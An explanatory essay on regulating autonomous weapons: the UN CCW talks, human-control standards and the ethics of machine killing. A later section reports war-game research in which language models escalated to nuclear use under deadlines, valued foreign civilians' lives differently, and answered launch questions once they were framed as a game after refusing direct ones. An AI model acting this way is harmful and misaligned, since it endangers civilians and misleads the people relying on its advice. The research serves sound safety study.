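Critics call China's category of unacceptable weapons narrow because a weapon seems to need all five characteristics to fall within it. Few armed forces would want a weapon that kills indiscriminately and cannot be stopped, and the law already forbids indiscriminate attacks. A drone that hunts people by itself would fall outside the category if it had an off switch. China's description of acceptable weapons is stricter. It requires that a weapon can be suspended at any time, so a Ukrainian drone that flies on to its target after losing contact would not qualify. It is unclear what happens to weapons that fit neither description.

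Britain's 2017 doctrine on uncrewed aircraft also used a demanding definition, reserving the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand higher-level intent. Nobody had built such a system, so Britain could truthfully say that it had no autonomous weapons. In 2018 a House of Lords committee criticised the definition for differing from those used by other governments.

### How meaningful human control reached Geneva

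Article 36, a small British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 paper on British government policy. The group wanted governments to say how much human involvement each attack required, instead of debating whether a weapon counted as fully autonomous. In later work with the scholar Heather Roff, it listed the main elements of such control: predictable technology, accurate information for the user, human judgment, a chance to intervene in time, and accountability.

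In 2014 governments began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. Many delegations at once took up the phrase "meaningful human control". It was popular partly because it was vague, and almost nobody wanted to argue against meaningful control. The United States preferred its own standard of appropriate human judgment.

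A group of governmental experts took over the talks in 2017. By 2023 it had agreed that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that the treaty's members then asked the group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This mandate allowed governments to agree on wording without agreeing on whether it would be law.

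The main draft uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and omits "meaningful". The phrase combines "judgement", the American term, with "control", the campaigners' term, and "context-appropriate", which Britain also uses. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, listed a side event at the group's last session whose title included "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'". Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that people can be meaningfully responsible for weapons only if they have meaningful control over them. This objection is stronger against NATO's wording than against the draft, which at least lists measures of control.

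### The draft's measures

The group's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, covers weapons that identify, select and engage targets without intervention by an operator. A weapon doesn't escape the definition because a person has set its target parameters. Among other measures, states should:

- limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without a human;
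- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself;
- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

The draft also bans using these weapons when their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. This addresses the problem of the Aegis captain leaving a firing rule active for a week.

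In an August 2026 working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, supported a later draft as a basis for treaty negotiations but wanted two additions. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The committee found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The other, which earlier drafts had included, would restrict targets to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. This would exclude objects such as a civilian bus, which is a lawful target while carrying troops but may be carrying commuters again by the time a drone finds it.

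The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, called the result monumental and said it includes a requirement for human judgment and control. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced important deletions at the last minute, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean magazine 한겨레21, also reports that phrases on human control and protection had disappeared. These accounts can all be true if the report kept the general requirement but lost some of the detail.

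The final definition, also new, covers any "combination" of weapons and other technology that is "capable of" finding and attacking a target without intervention by its operator, in a way that results in loss of life. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari points out that earlier drafts required the parts to be functionally integrated. Under the looser wording, a sensor or analysis program that might feed data to an autonomous weapon could count as part of it and need a legal review. The chair said the new wording meant the same as the old. If Sari is right, a UN instrument might cover targeting software that falls outside the American directive whenever that software is connected to a weapon that can fire by itself.

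### One swarm under two standards

Suppose a British brigade sends 20 drones to hunt for 30 minutes for military vehicles in a five-by-four-kilometre area. Each drone carries four small bombs. An operator sees the swarm on a map and can recall it while the radio link works, but the drones attack without needing her approval. The table compares the December 2025 draft with British policy.

| Question | UN draft | British policy |
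|---|---|---|
| Must someone supervise the swarm live? | No | Not if limits set beforehand are enough for the context |
| Are the area and time limit enough? | No, states should also limit target types and the number of attacks | Possibly |
| Must the operator be able to recall it? | Not if the drones can shut down or destroy themselves | Depends on the context |
| Who is responsible? | People in a responsible chain of command | The commander, with a named senior officer overseeing the organisation's AI |

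The clearest difference is the limit on the number of attacks. With four bombs each, the drones can make 80 attacks:

*expected wrong attacks = number of attacks × share of wrong identifications*

If the software misidentifies one target in 20, a swarm that uses all its bombs will make four wrong attacks on average. Limiting the swarm to 20 attacks reduces that average to one. British policy would allow the brigade to set such a limit but does not list it as a standard measure.

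A shared limit of 20 attacks also requires the drones to share a count by radio, so they can't track the total if jamming cuts the links between them. The brigade could instead limit each drone to one attack, which needs no radio but wastes bombs if most of the vehicles are near a few of the drones.

The draft is weaker on recall than it appears. Because it says "and/or", a swarm that nobody can contact may still comply if every drone destroys itself after 30 minutes. That timer would not protect a school bus that enters the area after five minutes. During the talks, governments considered stronger wording that would have required people to remain able to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. One delegation objected that this was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds, according to a transcript published by the United Nations. The objection is reasonable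 for a ship's gun but much weaker for a swarm that searches for half an hour. A rule could require a working recall link for long searches and exempt short defensive engagements.

The Red Cross's additions would change the mission more than either standard would. The swarm could attack tanks, even though people are inside them, because the target profile describes a vehicle. It could not attack soldiers on foot or a civilian lorry that an army had borrowed. China's list of unacceptable characteristics would not rule out the swarm, since the operator can recall it and it attacks only certain targets.

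Britain's policy has one advantage over the draft because it already applies to British forces. The draft is not binding, and most of its measures are phrased as things states "should" do.

### The decision of 21 November 2026

After the expert group adopted its report, governments had to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) argued that the report understated the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, proposed 2028, with 15 days of negotiations in both 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026).

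The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that states should choose their own methods of human control. The United States favoured voluntary norms. Israel also opposed binding rules, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). At the September meeting, Britain and China welcomed the expert group's report and asked for a next step that everyone could accept, but did not call for a binding treaty.

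In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Løvold describes how the proposal shrank over the last days of the November conference:

| Time | Task proposed for the expert group |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
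| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Løvold campaigns for a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, including a report that the Russian delegation had no instructions to accept any negotiations. But The Straits Times also describes Russia repeatedly objecting on the final day, and the outcome matches Løvold's account.

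The experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the mandate as a significant step forward. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Thöni has a point, because the group now has to produce an instrument rather than just elements of one. But Russia and the United States can still block a binding version in 2028, and the mandate adds no new incentive for them to accept one.

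JURIST reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. These states could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither of those treaties. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would bind only its members, though it might make such weapons less acceptable in other countries. Members may also leave if they feel threatened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began leaving the landmine treaty in 2025 because they feared a Russian attack.

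## Arguments for and against human responsibility for strategy and killing

The experts who will draft the UN instrument have to decide why human control is needed, because different reasons call for different rules. If the aim is to have someone to blame, a person's signed approval before launch may be enough. But even careful preset limits would not satisfy a requirement that a person weigh the value of each life.

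### The responsibility gap

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A country can fight justly only if it is fair to hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. Blaming the programmers is unfair, because they built the weapon to make its own choices.
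3. Blaming the commander is unfair, because she could not predict or control those choices.
4. Blaming the machine is pointless, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
5. Nobody is therefore responsible, so using such weapons is wrong.

The claim about the commander is the weakest. She can't predict which vehicle a drone will misidentify, but with good testing she can know how often it makes such mistakes. If it misidentifies one target in 50 and she orders 100 attacks, she should expect about two mistakes. She chose to take that risk, much as an artillery officer does. *Warfare* (2026), an entry in a reference work, likewise argues that the person who decides to use the weapon is a better candidate for blame than the weapon, though it concedes that this may seem unfair when the machine does something unpredictable.

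Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, assigns responsibility through the chain of command, which already divides it among many people. On this view, a tester is responsible for the test, an official for approving the weapon, and a commander for where she sent it. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest instead that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do.

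A blank cheque guarantees that someone will answer for the deaths, but it can mean punishing a volunteer who isn't guilty because she couldn't have foreseen them. Schulzke's solution is fairer because people answer for their own decisions, but each person's share of the responsibility can become too small to matter. Several offices handled the outdated record behind the Minab strike, and the Pentagon has still not published who was at fault.

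The gap is therefore narrower than Sparrow claims. It covers failures that no reasonable test would have revealed, and similar accidents happen with ordinary weapons. The argument gives armies a strong reason to test weapons thoroughly and record who approved them, but it does not show that a person must approve each attack.

### Dignity

Even if someone always answered for the deaths, a machine's decision to kill might wrong the victim. Heyns, in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, told the UN Human Rights Council in 2013 that "robots should not have the power of life and death" over people. His reason, as Stop Killer Robots' *In Memoriam, Christof Heyns* recalls, was that "machines lack morality and mortality". The philosopher Peter Asaro had argued in 2012 that people have a duty not to hand the decision to kill to an automated process.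 The dignity argument can be put in four steps:

1. Anyone who deliberately kills a person owes that person some recognition of the value of their life.
2. Only someone who understands what a life is worth can give that recognition.
3. A machine does not understand this.
4. A machine that decides to kill someone therefore wrongs them, even if a soldier could lawfully have fired the same shot.

Human Rights Watch relies on the third step when it objects that these machines would kill without the human capacity to understand or respect the value of a life. Sparrow's later paper, *Robots and respect* (2016), makes a related case that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for enemy combatants. A published reply, *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that the difference between these weapons and accepted ones is illusory. A gunner who shells a map reference, for example, gives no thought to the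 individuals there. A defender of the dignity argument can answer that somebody at least decided to attack those people in that place, but a commander who sends a drone to search a small area for ten minutes has made nearly the same decision.

Heller (2023) objects that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who sees accurately and reasons well, whereas real soldiers also shoot at shapes in the dark out of fear. This doesn't refute the dignity argument, since its defenders can say that such killings are wrong too, but it means the argument also applies to some killing by humans. If the 20-second approvals reported in Gaza are typical, the people who approve strikes there hardly recognise the value of their targets' lives either. *Crimes of Dispassion* extends the worry to systematic killing in general, which people carried out in colonial wars and genocides long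 before AI.

The dignity argument is hardest to defend for autonomous weapons that would make fewer mistakes than soldiers, although nobody has shown that such weapons exist. If soldiers clearing a town would wrongly kill 100 civilians and autonomous weapons would wrongly kill 60, anyone who insists on soldiers must accept 40 more deaths so that a person makes each decision. The argument also has little force against a gun that shoots down missiles. It best supports a narrower rule, like the ban the Red Cross wants on autonomous weapons that target people.

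### Who weighs the harm to civilians

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called it "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant" for machines to determine proportionality in life-or-death situations, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Human rights and lethal autonomous weapons*. Proportionality is the legal rule against excessive civilian harm, and it gives rise to a third argument:

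1. An attack is unlawful if the civilian harm that the attacker expects is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.
2. No formula converts one into the other, because the advantage depends on the purpose of the operation and on events elsewhere.
3. A machine cannot make this comparison, and no court can try it for getting the comparison wrong.
4. A human must therefore judge every attack.

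A critic can accept the first three steps of the argument and still reject its conclusion. The law of war places the duty to take precautions on those who plan or decide on an attack, so a commander can weigh civilian harm against military advantage before launch and limit the weapon accordingly. Deptula argues in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that autonomous weapons could improve compliance with the law if they have responsible design, suitable controls and experienced operators.

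This reply works only while the commander's assessment remains true. Suppose that at dawn she accepts a risk to five civilians who live beside a bridge because destroying it would trap an enemy brigade. By noon the brigade has crossed. The expected harm is the same, but most of the military advantage is gone. A drone authorized to attack until evening would still destroy the bridge. A judgment of proportionality therefore needs an expiry time, which may be long before the drone runs out of fuel.

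### The case for delegation

In some situations, a person can't make the decision to fire. A ship's crew doesn't have time to assess each of several missiles that arrive together, and a Ukrainian drone pilot whose link has failed can't assess the target. Machines also keep soldiers out of danger. A robot that enters a building first can wait to see whether the person inside is armed, because no soldier dies if it waits too long. The usual objection is that a government may find it easier to start a war if it risks fewer of its own people.

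The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in a 2009 book that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than people do. A robot doesn't have to shoot first to protect itself and feels no anger when a comrade dies. It also need not suffer from "scenario fulfillment", the tendency to reject evidence of a mistake, which Navy medical officers suspected aboard the Vincennes. *Warfare* also cites research suggesting that up to 45% of American soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent person. A machine that kept a full record would not leave out such incidents to protect a comrade.

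Arkin's claim is about what machines could become, so present failures don't refute it, but the available evidence is discouraging. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased, with no sign that the software reduced it. The software may not have caused the increase, since other parts of the air campaign may have changed. The software helped people find targets but did not attack on its own, so the case tests Arkin's claim only indirectly.

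The legal scholar Marta Bo, replying to Heller, rejects framing the question as humans against machines and denies that gaps in accountability are inevitable. That framing leaves out a third option, a person assisted by a machine. If software catches some human errors and people catch some of the software's, the combination could do better than either alone. But the Patriot crews of 2003 show that people may not catch the machine's mistakes.

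### An error in Afghanistan

In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

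A supporter of Arkin could cite this as an example of the mistakes exhausted people make. Ramos, by contrast, would let AI only inform the decision, though he thinks it might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. He argues that a soldier in close combat has to infer what people intend. A child crouching beside a road, for example, may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He expects fully autonomous weapons to be more suitable at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace.

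Ramos's experience supports using AI as an adviser better than it supports keeping the final decision human. The platoon failed to recognise its own side rather than misreading a stranger's intentions, and software that tracks friendly positions might be good at recognising friendly forces. The child by the road is a stronger reason for human judgment, but that example comes from a different kind of fighting. Ramos may also be too confident about air combat, given that Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft.

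### The moral crumple zone

Ramos had the authority to refuse and several sources of information, so he could fairly accept the blame. A supervisor of autonomous weapons may have less of both. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. That person protects the reputation of the machine and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. An Army board came close to putting an officer in this position after the Patriot shootings, when it recommended a reprimand for not aborting an interceptor that the officer may never have meant to launch.

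Suppose that a battle manager is supervising twelve drones and one of them destroys a bus. The possible causes below are invented.

| Why it happened | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The software identified the bus as an army truck, and the screen showed a truck | The developers and testers |
| The search area included a bus route that nobody had checked | Whoever set the limits |
| The alert appeared while she was dealing with another drone | Whoever gave her twelve drones |
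| She had a clear picture and a full minute to stop the attack, but did nothing | The battle manager |

In all four cases, the log shows that she could have stopped the attack by pressing a key and didn't. An investigator who relies only on the log will blame her each time, although only the last failure is clearly hers. She also shares the blame for the unchecked route if she set the limits herself.

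The battle manager model creates a crumple zone when a force keeps the supervisor's formal veto but gives her too many machines, too little time or a misleading screen. The force can avoid this by recording who set the limits and who decided how many drones she would supervise. Investigators also need to reconstruct what she could see. Even fair investigations won't remove all the harm. *Conscientious Centaurs* examines how people become morally enmeshed with the machines they work with, which may contribute to moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something they believe was wrong.

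### What the law expects of a commander

Criminal law is kinder to a powerless supervisor. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a military commander is responsible for crimes by her forces if she meets three conditions:

- She had effective control over the people who committed them.
- She knew about the crimes, or should have known in the circumstances.
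- She failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within her power to prevent or stop them, or to report them for investigation.

Judges at the International Criminal Court consider what a commander could have done. In 2018 they acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered the limits on his power over troops in another country. A battle manager who has only two seconds to veto a strike could make a similar defence. Since actual control matters more than rank or job title, the responsible superior may be the officer who set the limits and assigned the drones.

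This law is awkward to apply to machines because it assumes that a subordinate has committed a crime, and a drone can't form the guilty intent that most serious crimes require. Prosecutors would probably have to charge the commander over her own use of the weapon. An honest mistake by a person or a machine is not the crime of intentionally attacking civilians. The 2019 UN principle that accountability cannot pass to machines does not specify which person should be held accountable. Military discipline can cover some of the cases that criminal law does not, since an officer can be punished for neglecting her duties without having committed a war crime.

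If courts did treat drones like subordinates, the duty to know would matter most after the first mistake. Suppose one of a battle manager's twelve drones hits a bus at 14:00 and she learns of it at 14:05. Before then, she may have had no reason to expect the error. If she leaves the other eleven flying with the same settings and one hits a second bus at 14:20, she can hardly claim she had no warning. The duty would also apply before launch, because a commander who never asked how her weapons fail has a poor excuse for not knowing.

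### Why cheap predictions need judgment

Hardly anyone proposes leaving strategic intent to software. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have promised in some form to let only people decide on a nuclear attack.

In 2022, the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay gave an economic reason for keeping people in charge. They argued that AI makes prediction cheaper, which increases demand for the things used with it, data and judgment. By judgment they mean deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. Suppose software predicts that bombing a port would shorten a war by a month, with a 5% chance of drawing in a neighbouring country. Even if both estimates are accurate, someone still has to decide whether the month is worth the risk, and more predictions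 like this mean more such decisions.

Lindsay's later article, *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, revisits the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for an automated shield against nuclear missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from the project's panel on computing for battle management because he thought the software could never be trustworthy. Engineers couldn't test it under realistic conditions, and the enemy could change its missiles and decoys on the day of battle. Parnas argued that military software became reliable because people repaired it in use, and the armed forces sometimes flew programmers to ships by helicopter to do so. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs. AI can now rewrite software much faster than those programmers could, but someone would still have to notice during the battle that the software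 was wrong.

Goldfarb and Lindsay make a good case that human judgment becomes more valuable as armed forces adopt AI, but armed forces may still fail to provide enough of it. If an army uses AI to produce ten times as many options but has the same number of senior officers, those officers will give each option less thought.

### Escalation at machine speed

Keeping people in charge of strategy is harder if machines' tactical choices can change it. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) ask in *AI Command and Staff* what happens when a tactical initiative replaces the goals a commander originally assigned. For example, an autonomous boat guarding a strait might chase an attacker into a neutral country's harbour and leave its own government with a second enemy. Summers (2026) starts from the premise, in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, that the Western alliance has drawn its strength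 from moral legitimacy for eighty years. If that is right, a country can lose its allies through wrongful strikes even if its leaders chose every war aim themselves.

Speed adds to the danger. Arms control specialists worried about automated escalation in the 1980s, and one called the systems "destruction-entrusted automatic devices", or DEAD. A simple model shows how the process could run away. Suppose that each side has told its machines how many strikes to return for each one they receive, and that a single mistaken strike starts the exchange:

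*strikes in the nth reply = (strikes returned for each one received)ⁿ*

If two sides answer every strike with two, a single strike grows to 1,024 by the tenth reply, whereas one-for-one replies never grow. Machines that respond within a minute would reach the tenth reply within ten minutes. Leaders who take six hours over each reply would take two and a half days, and would have ten chances to stop the escalation.

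The two-for-one rule, which people wrote, causes the spiral in this model. Speed doesn't cause it, but it removes the time in which anyone could notice that the rule was a mistake. Real forces would run out of weapons or targets, so the numbers would not grow forever. The model suggests that leaders who want to control strategy must approve the rules for retaliation as well as the aims of the war.

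### Language models as wartime leaders

Recent war games have tested whether large language models escalate when they play national leaders. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and only that player knew about the change.

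Tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, appeared in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused the other two after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme nuclear option. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks.

Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. Without a deadline, it lost all four matches against other models and rarely used nuclear weapons. With one, it won six of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. A model that passes a safety test without time pressure may therefore behave very differently in a crisis. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

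League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result. They simulated a crisis between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute and let the AI players set their own agendas. The players avoided war, and did so again after one side, Red, received tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers then gave Red an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players began using nuclear weapons. League and Dawson suggest that a game's objectives may cause escalation more than the models' character does. They ran each version only a few times and, unlike Payne, let players write their own moves, so they can't yet separate the explanations.

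If they are right, how a person states the aim may matter more than any later approval. That supports having humans set strategic intent, but it also makes careless wording dangerous. A real government could easily order its forces to settle a dispute on its terms without meaning for them to use nuclear weapons.

### Individual choices and whole games

Jensen and colleagues tested single decisions instead of whole games. They gave 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models, varied the country and wording, and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. The models recommended threatening to use them 8% to 22% of the time.

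Rates this low seem to contradict Payne's 95%, but a small risk adds up over a long game:

*chance of at least one nuclear use = 1 − (1 − chance per choice)ⁿ*

Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so the two players made roughly 31 choices between them. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, at least one player would use nuclear weapons in 47% of games. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the setting, since Payne's players faced an opponent who was also escalating.

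Inconsistency may be a bigger problem for an adviser than aggression. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and something milder in others. A general who asked once would not know that asking again might have produced different advice. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so it is unclear how much experts would disagree with one another or change their own answers.

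Models also chose a nuclear threat or attack more often when advising North Korea (31% of the time) than when advising the United States (10%). Some of this may reflect real differences in nuclear policy, but those differences don't explain the result of an informal test in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026). Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to decide whether to kill 1,000 enemy civilians to save 1,000 of its own. It attacked in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, but in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese. The law protects civilians equally whatever their nationality. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern, so not all language models have it.

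Even the language of a question can affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the last round of a crisis in which only their side had nuclear weapons, and varied only the language. Jensen and colleagues cite a finding that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Several models refused to answer a direct question about launching, but all nine took part once the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. Refusals are therefore a weak safeguard if a planning tool phrases its questions like a game.

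### Controlling the advice

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, consider calls to restrict large language models premature because users can make the models less aggressive. They repeated part of a 2024 war game by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, in which eight AI-run nations interact for 14 days. All five models in the original game escalated. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports a 2025 study with similar results for 12 newer models.

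Elbaum and Panter used one small model, Mistral-7B, and ran each version ten times. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting reduced its average escalation score by 57%. Reducing the randomness of its answers almost to zero cut the score by 48%. The de-escalation prompt was fewer than 50 words long, so this precaution is easy to add.

But the experiment didn't measure whether the nations achieved their aims. A less aggressive adviser isn't always better. GPT-5.2, for example, lost every open-ended match against the other models because of its restraint. The result also means that a few words in a hidden prompt can change the strategic advice a country receives. Whoever writes those words is making policy, so leaders need to know what is in the prompt.

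Games in which people receive AI advice are closer to how armed forces use these systems now. At the US Army War College in July 2025, Wilcox and Metcalf watched a team ask Donovan, Scale AI's system, for a plan. The plan did not account for limits on resources. The team noticed this thirty minutes into the game, but one member still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." In a separate exercise about a Chinese cyberattack, students eventually proposed a much less aggressive policy than the software had first recommended. They also forgot about Taiwan, and the software did not remind them.

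These are anecdotes, as Wilcox and Metcalf acknowledge, but they show how differently people can treat the same sort of advice. The students had time to develop their own position, while the team adopted the machine's plan before forming one. Having people write down their own plan before they see the machine's would be a simple safeguard against advice becoming orders, the outcome predicted in the minotaur argument.

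There is also some evidence that people are more restrained than models. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which models acted significantly more aggressively than national security experts in a US–China crisis. In *Position*, Matlin (2026) argues that no war game using language models should inform policy without an auditable safety case, a documented argument that its use is safe. One danger Matlin lists is "decision laundering", which presumably means presenting a human choice as the game's finding. Scale AI sells AI to the military, but its *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) opposes letting AI make nuclear decisions.

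### What the public accepts

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". The uses ranged from finding supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

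The autonomous lethal system had the least support in every country, but its average rating fell below the scale's midpoint only in Britain, at 3.89. Support was higher for uses that did not involve killing, and among lethal uses it fell as the machine took over more of the decision. Jungherr and colleagues conclude that people accept much of military AI and are most uneasy about machines that kill without human oversight.

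General attitudes to AI best predicted support for its military use. People who expected AI to benefit society were much more favourable, and people readier to use military force were somewhat more favourable. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to overall support for the six uses, but it did predict opposition to the autonomous lethal system. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of military AI, possibly because they think a powerful technology is dangerous to leave to an enemy.

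The question about autonomous killing described a defensive system on a battlefield, and people might be less willing to accept a drone that searches a town for targets. The survey also took place before the Iran war and the strike on the school at Minab, which may have changed opinions. None of the six questions described a person who supervises many weapons and can veto their attacks, so the survey doesn't show whether the public would accept a battle manager as enough human control.
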